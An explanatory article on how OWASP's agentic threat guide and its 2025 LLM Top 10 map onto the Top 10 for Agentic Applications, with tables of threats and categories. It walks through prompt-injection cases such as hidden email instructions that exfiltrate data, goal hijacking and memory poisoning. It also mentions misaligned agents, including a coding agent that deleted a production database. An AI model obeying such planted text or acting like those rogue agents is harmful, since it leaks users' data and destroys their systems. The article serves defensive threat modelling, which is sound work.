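# How OWASP's agentic threat guide and its 2025 LLM Top 10 became the Top 10 for Agentic Applications

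## What are the three lists, and in what order did they appear?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an open community that publishes free guidance on software security. Most programmers know it for the OWASP Top 10, a short list of the most serious risks to web applications. In 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it released a similar list for applications that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its AI work is now part of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which OWASP (2025) describes as an open-source community of experts who write practical guidance on generative AI and AI agents.

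Three of the project's documents came out within about thirteen months, and the third draws on the other two. The 2025 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM list) appeared in November 2024. OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025), the threat guide, followed on 17 February 2025, and its first version had fifteen numbered threats. On 9 December 2025, OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 (the agentic list) and released version 1.1 of the threat guide.

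### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A simple chatbot takes a message and returns text. An agent is software in which the model also decides what to do next, and the software acts on that decision. Version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists planning, memory and tool use as typical capabilities of agents. A tool is any function that the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or an email service. The model receives a goal, picks a step and writes a request to call a tool. Ordinary program code runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step.

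Tools let a model act on its errors. In one of OWASP's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker manipulates the call that a booking system makes, and the system reserves 500 seats instead of one. Memory lets an error persist after the conversation that caused it. In another scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel agent program until the program stores the rule, and the program then books charter flights for free.

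Agents also need accounts and keys to reach other systems, and they often borrow these from a user or a service. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the co-lead of the agentic list, gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent that should have had little authority. An attacker can then get the second agent to make a private repository public. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it has more authority than the person giving it orders and cannot tell which orders deserve that authority.

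Another difference, shown by the second agent in that example, is that agents can work together. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass messages or tasks to one another, often under a coordinating agent that splits up the work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has made it easier to connect agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) has made it easier to connect them to each other. Sotiropoulos describes a progression from consumer chatbots to company chatbots that fetch passages from internal documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), then to single agents, groups of agents, and finally agents that connect to other people's tools and agents over the internet. At each step the model reads more text from more sources, including some text written by strangers.

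That matters because of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was meant only to read. Instructions and data both reach the model as text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. Sotiropoulos gives an example modelled on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with a hidden request to reply with the whole conversation and its earlier attachments. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it treats the hidden request as part of the job and sends the material out, without the employee clicking on anything.

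### The LLM list, 2025 edition

The LLM list covers any application that runs on a language model, whether or not the application acts on its own. OWASP ranks the ten risks, and a development team with limited time can use them to decide what to work on first. The list already addresses agents in LLM06, Excessive Agency.

| Code | Entry | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2025 | Prompt Injection | Crafted text makes the model do something that its operator did not intend. |
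| LLM02:2025 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals personal data, business secrets or details of the model. |
| LLM03:2025 | Supply Chain | Third-party models, data or platforms bring in flaws or sabotage. |
| LLM04:2025 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model and so plants errors, bias or a backdoor. |
| LLM05:2025 | Improper Output Handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it. |
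| LLM06:2025 | Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job needs. |
| LLM07:2025 | System Prompt Leakage | Outsiders learn the developer's standing instructions and any secrets in them. |
| LLM08:2025 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable store behind a RAG system let attackers plant or extract content. |
| LLM09:2025 | Misinformation | The model produces false but believable statements, and people rely on them. |
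| LLM10:2025 | Unbounded Consumption | Unlimited use of the model runs up costs or takes the service down. |

### The threat guide

Threat modelling means examining a system from an attacker's side before an attack happens. OWASP reduces it to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The threat guide helps mainly with the second and third. It is for people who build and defend agents, including developers, architects, test engineers and security staff. It gives them a reference architecture of an agent, a catalogue of threats, attack scenarios for each threat, and countermeasures.

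OWASP limited the catalogue to threats that are new with agents or are agentic variants of older ones, and it refers the reader to its existing lists for everything else. RAG security is the clearest example. Agents depend heavily on RAG, but OWASP treats its weaknesses as a basic problem of LLM applications and refers the reader to LLM08. So the fifteen threats do not cover everything that can go wrong with an agent, and a team that used the guide alone would miss the general risks.

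*Agent Security*, a reader's review of the guide, and *Threat Taxonomy*, part of an independent threat-modelling playbook, both number the original threats T1 to T15. The descriptions below are close to the review's.

| Code | Threat in version 1.0 | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Memory Poisoning | An attacker plants false data in the agent's short-term or long-term memory. |
| T2 | Tool Misuse | Deceptive prompts make the agent abuse tools that it has permission to use. |
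| T3 | Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits loose or inherited permissions to do something forbidden. |
| T4 | Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts the system's computing power, memory or outside services. |
| T5 | Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Believable falsehoods from a model spread through systems and distort decisions. |
| T6 | Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's plans or objectives. |
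| T7 | Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent takes harmful or forbidden actions, sometimes behind deceptive answers. |
| T8 | Repudiation & Untraceability | Poor records leave nobody able to establish what the agent did or why. |
| T9 | Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent or as a human user. |
| T10 | Overwhelming Human in the Loop | An attacker floods or confuses the people who must check the agent's decisions. |
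| T11 | Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets malicious code to run where the agent writes or executes code (RCE is remote code execution). |
| T12 | Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker puts false information into the messages between agents. |
| T13 | Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent acts outside the reach of monitoring. |
| T14 | Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | A person exploits the trust and delegation between agents to gain privileges. |
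| T15 | Human Manipulation | An attacker uses an agent that people trust to mislead them. |

In version 1.1, OWASP gives readers six questions about their system, and each yes points to a group of threats. If the agent works out its own steps, T6, T7 and T8 apply. If it relies on stored memory, T1 and T5 apply, and if it can act through tools or system commands, T2, T3, T4 and T11 do. T9 applies if the system authenticates users, tools or services. If the system needs human involvement, T10 and T15 apply, and if it consists of several agents, T12, T13 and T14 do. A team with a single coding agent can therefore skip the last group. The method shows which threats are relevant to a design but not which to fix first, and the threat numbers don't rank them by seriousness.

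The review *Agent Security* rates every threat as "High" or "Medium" risk, although OWASP's table in version 1.1 has columns only for descriptions and mitigations. The review also sorts thirteen of the fifteen threats into immediate, medium-term and long-term priorities, with T1, T2, T6 and T7 first, and leaves out T4 and T8. These ratings and priorities are one reader's judgement, with no data behind them.

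OWASP reworded some of the fifteen threats in version 1.1. T9 now also covers the theft of an agent's own permanent identity, such as an account in a company directory, and T13 now includes "infectious backdoors", where one compromised agent passes malicious logic to others. The document is now inconsistent about whether T7 needs an attacker. In the summary table, T7 now arises when agents develop misaligned strategies without direct malicious input, but the longer description still begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection before turning to the model's own tendency to get round constraints.

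Version 1.1 also adds two threats, T16 for the abuse of protocols between agents and T17 for supply chain compromise. Codes above T15 are ambiguous, because *Threat Taxonomy* uses T16 to T47 for a different, extended catalogue that follows MAESTRO, a method of modelling threats by architectural layer.

### The agentic list

By the spring of 2025, the threat guide had become the base for OWASP's other work on agents. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published that April, describes it as the project's master taxonomy of agentic threats. By contrast, OWASP (2025) presents the agentic list as a selection of the most critical risks, which condenses a large body of earlier guidance and gives builders, defenders and decision-makers a starting point. Sotiropoulos calls the list a compass. He says its goals include focusing on ten risks with examples and practical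 countermeasures, drawing on real incidents as well as expert opinion, and linking to other standards, including the threat guide and the LLM list.

OWASP says more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed. A board with members from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the result. The ten categories are listed below.

| Code | Category | In plain words |
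|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to achieve. |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way while staying within its permissions. |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with inherited, stored or leaked authority that it should not have. |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A hostile or compromised component, such as a plugin, model or MCP server, corrupts the agent. |
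| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution (RCE) | Crafted or poisoned input leads the agent to write or run unsafe code. |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupt stored or retrieved content distorts the agent's later reasoning and actions. |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Weak protection lets attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents. |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and does more harm as it goes. |
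| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts deceptive or wrong output too far and takes the harmful step. |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own. |

Some of these definitions depend on a single condition. Either ASI02 or ASI03 can result in a deleted database, but under ASI02 the agent was authorized to use the tool, while under ASI03 it used authority it should never have received. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, classifies an incident as ASI09 only if a human takes the consequential action. An agent that persuades a clerk to make a fraudulent payment therefore falls under ASI09, but one that makes the payment itself does not.

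OWASP numbers the categories from one to ten, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes them as ranked. Some categories appear under earlier names in OWASP's press release of 10 December 2025 and Sotiropoulos's slides of January 2026. The press release calls Agent Goal Hijack "Agent Behavior Hijacking". In the slides, an overview labelled "Release Candidate" lists ASI06 as Memory & Context Injection, while a later slide gives the final name, Memory & Context Poisoning.

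In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote that the entries respond to real incidents and are "not theoretical risks". The post names a case for six of the ten, including EchoLeak for ASI01 and, for ASI10, the coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database. For ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09, it describes a kind of failure but names no event. Those four risks may still be real, since a launch post is not a full inventory, but the claim that the list is drawn from incidents is better supported for some entries than for others.

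A Top 10 is useful because it is short, but that also limits it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both of OWASP's Top 10s with turning scattered research into categories that teams can test against, but finds that they give little detail on how attacks unfold and are hard to translate into specific controls. Cisco was presenting its own framework, so it had a reason to stress the gaps. Still, the lack of attack detail is consistent with how OWASP divided its material, because it put many of its attack scenarios in the threat guide.

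### Which editions are current

The 2025 LLM list came out in 2024, and the agentic list "for 2026" came out in 2025. Neither Top 10 replaces the other. When the agentic list appeared, Steve Wilson, the founder of the LLM list, said that the older list would remain a core resource with regular updates. The project has since issued a new edition of the LLM list, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026. That edition is current as of December 2026, but the agentic list was developed with reference to the 2025 edition.

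Version 1.1 of the threat guide and the first edition of the agentic list, both from December 2025, are still the current documents for agents. In its September press release on the new LLM list, OWASP (2026) mentioned a mapping to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications but announced no successor to it. *The Agent Incident Registry*, also from September, codes 451 records by the existing ten categories. In November OWASP published a second part of its data security guidance and *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide for builders and defenders, again without announcing a revised list. The project has scheduled an Agentic AI Security Summit in London for 9 December 2026, exactly a year after the date on the agentic list, which it also launched at a London summit. A new edition there would be unsurprising, but as of mid-November OWASP had not promised one.

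## How does OWASP map the older entries onto the ten agentic categories?

The agentic list includes a matrix that maps its ten categories to T-codes from the threat guide and to codes from the LLM list. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues call this a "shared language mapping" and extend it to AIVSS, OWASP's separate system for scoring vulnerabilities. Sotiropoulos's slides list further mapping targets, including CycloneDX, a standard format for listing the components of a piece of software, and OWASP's Top 10 for the accounts and keys that programs use.

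These links save work for a company that has already tested a product against one list. If its engineers have tested for Tool Misuse (T2), they can look at ASI02 to see what is left to check. The links are weaker evidence of where a category came from, because OWASP can link two entries for different reasons.

### What a cross-reference claims

Older entries can be mapped to the same category for very different reasons, as with ASI08, Cascading Failures. *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI, lists two T-codes for the category, T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks) and T8 (Repudiation & Untraceability). It also lists LLM01 (prompt injection), LLM04 (data and model poisoning), and LLM06 (excessive agency) from the LLM list.

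Adversa AI describes a cascade as a fault that spreads along some route, is amplified, and damages the whole system. The five codes belong at different points in that sequence. Prompt injection is the main trigger, though poisoned data can also start one. Excessive agency amplifies the fault, since an agent with broad permissions can turn a mistake about "all files" into an operation on all of them. T5 is itself a cascade, but only of false statements. T8 applies near the end, when the cascade has swamped or corrupted the logs and investigators cannot work out which agent caused the harm.

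A cross-reference therefore means that two entries are related, whether as cause, consequence or special case, but not that they are the same risk. One of Adversa AI's hypothetical cases shows the difference. A pricing agent misreads the stock level as 1,000 units instead of 1,100 and raises the price by 3%. An inventory agent takes the higher price as a sign of falling demand and orders 5% less, which creates a real shortage, and the pricing agent raises the price again. After ten rounds the price has gone from $100 to $298 and orders have fallen by 76%. Nobody injected a prompt or poisoned any data, and each agent did the job it was built for. The case clearly belongs to ASI08, but T5 covers it only if the misread stock level counts as a hallucination.

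Adversa AI is a second-hand source, and it wrongly attributes its description of ASI08 to the threat guide, although ASI codes belong to the agentic list. It may have confused the two because version 1.1 of the guide came out on the same day as the list. The codes it gives for ASI08 are plausible, but they are one vendor's account of OWASP's mapping.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is a different kind of mapping, which connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, such as those of NIST and ISO. A company can use it to find safeguards for a risk it already knows about. It doesn't show which older entries a newer one came from, because two unrelated risks can call for the same safeguard.

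### The master table

The table below is a reconstruction of OWASP's matrix, not a copy, and has a row for each T-code in version 1.1 of the threat guide. Every pairing is inferred from the definitions of the threats and categories, including the short category definitions in Sotiropoulos's slides, except for the two codes that Adversa AI reports for ASI08.

For the inferred mappings, a threat goes with a category if the category's definition includes the threat's harmful act or the weakness that makes the act possible. A shared consequence is not enough, because almost any of the ten categories can lead to stolen data, and matching on consequences would connect nearly everything.

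| Threat | Categories | Basis of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | ASI06 | Inferred: both concern false content in an agent's memory. |
| T2 Tool Misuse | ASI02 | Inferred: both concern harmful use of tools that the agent may use. |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | ASI03 | Inferred: both concern loose or inherited permissions. |
| T4 Resource Overload | None | Inferred: no category's definition includes the exhaustion of resources. |
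| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | ASI08 | Inferred, and also reported by Adversa AI. |
| T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | ASI01, ASI07 | Inferred: ASI01 is about altered goals, and ASI07 includes goal manipulation in multi-agent systems. |
| T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | ASI09, ASI10 | Inferred: ASI10 is about agents that depart from their purpose, and ASI09 includes deceptive output. |
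| T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | ASI08 | Reported by Adversa AI only; the definitions alone suggest no category. |
| T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | ASI03, ASI07 | Inferred: ASI03 includes impersonation across agents, and ASI07 includes missing authentication. |
| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | ASI09 | Inferred, weakly: both concern attacks on the people who approve an agent's actions. |
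| T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | ASI05 | Inferred: both concern unsafe code that an agent writes or runs. |
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | ASI07 | Inferred: both concern false or altered messages between agents. |
| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | ASI10 | Inferred: both concern agents that act against the system they belong to. |
| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | ASI03 | Inferred, weakly: ASI03 includes privileges gained through delegation between agents. |
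| T15 Human Manipulation | ASI09 | Inferred: both concern people who trust an agent too far. |
| T16 Abuse of protocols between agents | ASI04, ASI07 | Inferred: ASI07 is about unprotected exchanges, and ASI04 includes hostile connections to MCP servers and outside agents. |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | ASI04 | Inferred: both concern hostile or corrupted components. |

Twelve of the seventeen threats map to one category each, four (T6, T7, T9 and T16) map to two, and T4 maps to none. Without Adversa AI's report, T8 would also map to none, leaving eleven threats with one category, four with two, and two with none. Based on the definitions alone, ten of the original fifteen threats map to one category, three to two, and two to none.

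The table maps at least one threat to every agentic category. ASI07 has the most, with four. ASI04 has only T16 and T17, which OWASP added to the guide on the day it published the agentic list, so none of the original fifteen threats maps to ASI04.

The least certain part of the count is whether an older entry matches one category or two. Four entries match two, and each of those double matches depends on a phrase in a short definition, such as "goal manipulation" in the definition of ASI07. A stricter reader could drop the second category in each case. No definition covers exhausted resources or poor records, on either a strict or a loose reading.

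OWASP's own matrix probably contains more links than this. The inferred links can be checked against a report of OWASP's codes only for ASI08, where the rule finds T5 but misses T8. One category is a small sample, but the rule probably misses links in other categories too, because it includes only threats that overlap with a category's subject, while OWASP's codes for ASI08 also include causes and consequences. For example, OWASP may have linked T4 to some category as a consequence, even though no category is about it. The official codes, which an audit may need, are in the appendix of the agentic list.

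### Why one threat can go to several categories

The threat guide and the agentic list classify the same attacks differently. Many of the guide's threats describe a single action by an attacker, such as posing as someone else (T9) or falsifying a message (T12). Some of the list's categories describe a weakness that allows several such actions, and ASI08 describes how a fault spreads, whatever caused it.

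In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI07, an attacker registers a fake agent using a cloned copy of a real agent's descriptor, the file by which agents recognise one another. Other agents accept it and send it coordination messages, and the attacker intercepts or changes privileged instructions. The false registration is T9 and the altered instructions are T12. ASI07 covers both because the agents had no reliable way to check who was sending the messages. If the fake agent had instead used a borrowed identity to gain access it should not have had, T9 would fit ASI03 better.

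His example for ASI09 involves two categories in sequence. A poisoned memory entry distorts an assistant's check of a supplier payment, the assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance operator approves a fraudulent transfer. T1 and ASI06 cover the poisoned entry, while T15 and ASI09 cover the operator's misplaced trust. A team that records only ASI09 would know to train its finance staff but might never clean the memory store.

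An older entry can map to more than one agentic category, which is common in security catalogues and not a mistake in itself. But it means a company can't convert its old records just by replacing codes. If it has logged an incident as T9, it has to look at what happened before it can choose between ASI03 and ASI07.

### Where the texts disagree

Some of the release-candidate definitions on Sotiropoulos's overview slide conflict with his later slides, and several of these conflicts would change a row in the table.

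The clearest case is ASI08. The overview slide defines it as a single fault that spreads through linked agents. The ASI08 slide's explanation of how this happens instead describes attackers who plant misleading content in an agent's memory, and it matches the explanation for ASI06 almost word for word. The example beneath it again describes a spreading fault, in which a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and the defence agents that rely on it shut down services. The explanation looks like a copying error. Anyone who took it literally would add ASI08 to the row for T1.

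The overview slide for ASI02 includes tool misuse through "prompt manipulation or privilege control". The later slide limits the category to tool use within policy and with the right permissions, and the plain definition matches. The table follows the narrower version. Under the wider one, T3 would belong to both ASI02 and ASI03, and the boundary between them would disappear.

The ASI04 example fits its category poorly. An attacker supplies crafted metadata or parameters to a GitHub tool, the tool returns output that suggests follow-up actions, and the agent carries them out with its own authorised credentials. The definition requires a poisoned or impersonated component, but the example doesn't show that anyone tampered with the tool. As described, it is closer to T6 and ASI01, because outside text redirects the agent, or to T2 and ASI02, because the agent misuses its legitimate access.

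The slides differ on whether an agent can count as rogue under ASI10 without an attacker. The overview slide limits the category to compromised or malicious agents, but the later slide adds misaligned ones and uses the Replit case, in which the agent invented a maintenance task for itself. Under the narrower definition, T7 maps less closely to ASI10, because T7 can arise without malicious input, according to version 1.1 of the threat guide.

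T10 is a similarly imperfect match for ASI09. In T10, an attacker floods or confuses the reviewers, while in ASI09 the reviewers believe the agent too readily. A tired reviewer may approve a payment without forming any belief about it. Adversa AI lists approval fatigue and exploited trust as separate ways a cascade can pass through people, so T10 could arguably also be linked to ASI08.

PointGuard AI, another security vendor, writes in its glossary that each entry "cross-maps to LLM01:2025 through LLM10:2025". Read literally, this would link every category to all ten LLM entries. Adversa AI lists only three for ASI08, so the phrase more likely means that OWASP drew the codes from that range. Adversa AI also puts facts that an attacker plants in a RAG store under LLM04, although LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, describes them at least as well.

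A code also needs its year, because the numbering can change between editions. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, Excessive Agency moved from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the LLM list, so it is now LLM03, which was Supply Chain in 2025. A reader who looks up an undated "LLM03" from December 2025 in the current edition will find the wrong risk.

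### A test for what became of each entry

A cross-reference can link entries that overlap only slightly, so it doesn't show whether an older threat survived. A reader can determine this for any entry by asking three questions, using only the two definitions.

1. Does the name survive? The wording may change, but the words for what goes wrong should reappear in the name of a category.
2. Does the definition survive? An event that met the old definition should still meet the definition of the category.
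3. Is there still a category whose main subject it is? A category does not count if the threat is only a cause, a consequence or an example within it.

The third question matters most. The older entries fall into four outcomes depending on the answers, and a fifth applies to agentic categories that aren't based on any older entry.

| Outcome | Name | Definition | Category with this main subject | Example |
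|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Survives | Survives with little change | Yes, and no other older entry shares it | T11 in ASI05 |
| Widened | Survives, at least in part | Survives inside a broader one | Yes, and the category now covers more | T1 in ASI06 |
| Merged | May disappear | Survives inside a broader one | Yes, but two or more older entries share it | T3 and T9 in ASI03 |
| Without a category | Usually disappears | May survive as a cause or consequence | No | T4 |
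| New | No older name to compare | No older definition to compare | The category exists, but no older entry had its subject | ASI04, against the original fifteen threats |

T11 carries over nearly unchanged. Its name went from "Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks" to "Unexpected Code Execution (RCE)", and both entries cover agents that write or run harmful code. T1 keeps its name and meaning within ASI06, which also covers retrieved content and the context window (the text in front of the model at a given moment). T3 and T9 both fall under ASI03.

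Matching entries by name alone would be misleading. "Cascading" appears in both T5 and ASI08, but the subject has widened from spreading falsehoods to spreading faults of any kind. "Rogue Agents" carries over unchanged from T13 to ASI10, but ASI10 also has to cover T7. Cross-references can mislead too. If Adversa AI is right, T8 is linked to ASI08, but no category is mainly about poor record-keeping, so T8 has no category of its own.

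The test requires some judgement, mostly about what counts as a main subject. T14 is the hardest case because ASI03 covers privileges that pass from one agent to another, but a person may exploit trust between agents without gaining any privilege. Whether a category is new also depends on the list used for comparison. ASI04 is new compared with the first version of the threat guide, but the LLM list already covered supply chain risk in LLM03:2025.

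## Which threats kept a category of their own?

In the reconstructed table, four agentic categories each come from a single threat: ASI01 from T6, ASI02 from T2, ASI05 from T11 and ASI06 from T1. Because OWASP didn't have to combine threats in these cases, the definitions show fairly directly what it changed when it turned a threat into a Top 10 entry.

The threat definitions below come from version 1.1 of the threat guide. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call that version a minor update "synchronised" with the agentic list, so OWASP may already have brought some of the guide's wording closer to the list's. Any such changes are probably small here, because the review *Agent Security* described the same four threats in much the same way before the update. The category definitions follow the wording quoted by Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board.

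| Descent | Definition in the threat guide | Definition in the agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| T6 to ASI01 | An attacker exploits weaknesses in the agent's planning and goal-setting to redirect its objectives and reasoning. | An attacker manipulates the agent's objectives, choice of tasks or decisions through prompts, deceptive tool output, malicious artefacts, messages between agents or poisoned outside data. |
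| T2 to ASI02 | An attacker uses deceptive prompts or commands to make the agent abuse its tools while it stays within its permissions. This includes agent hijacking. | The agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, such as deleting valuable data, calling costly services too often or leaking information. |
| T11 to ASI05 | An attacker exploits the places where an agent's code runs to inject malicious code, cause unintended behaviour or run unauthorised scripts. | An attacker exploits code generation or built-in tool access to reach remote code execution, local misuse or the exploitation of internal systems. |
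| T1 to ASI06 | An attacker exploits the agent's short-term or long-term memory to insert malicious or false data and exploit its context. | An attacker puts malicious or misleading data into the agent's stored and retrievable information, which makes its later reasoning, planning or tool use biased or unsafe, or helps data to leak. |

### From goal manipulation to goal hijack

T6 was called Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation. OWASP dropped "Intent Breaking" and changed "Manipulation" to "Hijack", a word the guide already used in the phrase "agent hijacking". Both entries have the same main subject, so T6 counts as kept.

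The new definition mostly adds detail about how an attacker manipulates the agent's goal. The guide's longer description of T6 lists prompt injection, compromised data sources and malicious tools, and ASI01 adds messages from other agents. Resilient Cyber quotes these as "forced" messages, but LatticeFlow's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, a vendor's version of the list with controls attached, has "forged", which makes more sense.

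The definition no longer mentions the mechanisms for planning and self-evaluation, so one of the guide's scenarios no longer has a clear place. Many agents use reflection, reviewing their own past steps before choosing the next one. In the guide's "reflection loop trap", an attacker sends the agent into endless self-analysis until it runs short of resources and cannot act in time. The attack doesn't change the agent's goal, so it would fit ASI01 only on a very generous reading of "decision pathways". It belongs with resource overload, which has no category.

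In the attacks that Resilient Cyber reports from the agentic list, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, a document or a calendar entry. The agent adopts the instruction and keeps working normally, but for the wrong purpose.

Prompt injection, the first entry on the LLM list, is the usual way to hijack an agent's goal. Adversa AI usefully separates the two by calling prompt injection a technique and goal hijack an outcome. It also says that a hijack persists across execution cycles, while an injection affects a single interaction. *Agent Goal Hijack*, a page by another vendor, Zealynx, says instead that a hijack on its own makes an agent do the wrong thing for one task. Zealynx's reading fits OWASP's definition better because that definition sets no minimum duration.

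### Tool misuse without an attacker

OWASP broadened T2 when it became ASI02. T2's definition begins with attackers who manipulate the agent, while ASI02's begins with the agent itself and also covers accidental misuse. In the same revision, OWASP added "Exploitation" to the name, although the definition no longer requires an attacker.

In one of the guide's scenarios, an attacker gets a customer service agent to chain two permitted actions. It looks up the records of high-value customers and then sends them out through an automated email system. Each step is legitimate, which makes the attack hard to detect. By contrast, one of the examples in ASI02's own definition is an agent that calls a costly service too often. An agent that keeps retrying a failed request can do that without any outside help. (It's also the only part of resource overload that the definition picks up.)

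TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also presents the agent as the actor, describing agents that "bent legitimate tools" to destructive ends. The phrase leaves open whether an attacker was involved, but ASI02 now applies either way.

The condition about permissions remains, but it separates ASI02 from ASI03 less cleanly than it seems to. Resilient Cyber lists over-privileged tool access among OWASP's examples of ASI02. Suppose a company gives an agent full control of a database that it only needs to read, and the agent deletes a table. The case meets the definition of ASI02 because the agent had permission, but it should never have had that permission, which is the subject of ASI03.

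### Agent hijacking appears under both T2 and T6

The guide's categories for tool misuse (T2) and goal manipulation (T6) already overlapped, because agent hijacking fell under both. Under T2, OWASP describes agent hijacking as an attack in which an agent takes in data that an attacker has manipulated and then carries out unintended actions, possibly with its tools. Under T6, it calls agent hijacking a common way to redirect an agent's objectives and refers the reader back to T2.

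The scenarios also combine the subjects of several threats. Three of the six scenarios for T2 carry the label "Tool Misuse or Agent Hijacking". In one of them, an attacker uses prompt injection to change the agent's goal (T6), which leads the agent to misuse a shell tool (T2) and execute a malicious operating system command (T11).

OWASP also applies the threats to an "enterprise copilot", an assistant with access to a user's email, files and calendar. In its T2 example, hidden instructions make the copilot search for sensitive data and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. In the first T6 example, hidden instructions in the inbox make the copilot search for sensitive data and put it in a link, which leaks the data when the user clicks. These two examples differ only in how the data gets out. A second T6 example does show a changed goal: the user asks for a summary of their email,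 and the copilot sends data to the attacker instead.

This overlap did little harm in a threat-modelling guide. Developers of an agent that plans its own steps and uses tools answer yes to two of the guide's questions, so they consider both threats. The recommended defences also differ, so a team loses nothing by applying both sets. For T6, OWASP suggests checking that the agent's goals stay consistent and recording how often something tries to change them. For T2, it suggests limiting which tools the agent can call, authenticating each call and running tools in isolated containers.

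The overlap matters more when people use a Top 10 to classify incidents. Two analysts could give the same hijacking different codes, so a count of tool misuse would depend on who classified the incidents.

### Does the new boundary work?

In the agentic list, OWASP moved the word "hijack" into the name of ASI01 and left agent hijacking out of the definition of ASI02. ASI01 concerns the agent's goal, and ASI02 concerns its use of tools. The table tests this division on four attacks from the threat guide, with the categories in the last column inferred from the definitions.

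| Attack | Did the goal change? | Did the agent misuse a tool? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters a function call, and a booking system reserves 500 seats instead of one. | No, it is still making a booking | Yes | ASI02 |
| Hidden text makes a copilot replace a supplier's bank details in its answer, and the user pays the attacker. | Yes | No, it only writes an answer | ASI01, plus ASI09 for the payment |
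| An email makes a copilot send out data instead of the summary that the user wanted. | Yes | Yes | ASI01 and ASI02 |
| Prompt injection changes an agent's goal, and it runs a malicious command through its shell tool. | Yes | Yes | ASI01, ASI02 and possibly ASI05 |

The first two rows show that the categories are distinct, since each can occur without the other. But the last two rows are the attacks that the guide called agent hijacking, and they still get at least two codes.

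Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, made the division more precise by turning the ten categories into rules for auditing an agent's records. They represent each run as a graph with nodes for the agent's goal, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and tools. Under the rule for ASI01, an auditor starts at the goal, traces back to see whether an untrusted source changed it, and traces forward to see whether the change drove later actions. Under the rule for ASI02, the auditor starts at the tool and traces back to what led to the call and forward to its effects.

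Both rules would find a violation in the email attack in the third row. They would start at different points in the graph but follow much the same path, because the malicious email led to both the new goal and the tool call.

Li and colleagues' rule for ASI02 is also narrower than OWASP's definition. It requires that untrusted content or abnormal feedback influenced the tool call, so an agent that deleted valuable data through its own bad judgement could meet the definition but not the rule. The condition suits their purpose, since they set out to audit attacks that begin with untrusted input, but it restores something close to the requirement for an attacker that OWASP had removed.

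They tried the system on four composite attacks in OpenClaw, an environment for running agents, and report that it accurately reconstructed the attack chains. One attack combined memory poisoning with tool misuse, and another a supply chain attack with unexpected code execution. The results support the tracing method, but they can't show whether auditors would reliably tell ASI01 from ASI02, since each attack deliberately involves more than one category.

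Cases that fit more than one category may well be the norm. Zealynx claims that most publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP software map to ASI01 and at least one other category. The classification is the vendor's own, but the reasoning behind it is sound. To do serious damage, an attacker has to redirect an agent that can reach something powerful. A hijacked agent with no tools can do little except write misleading text.

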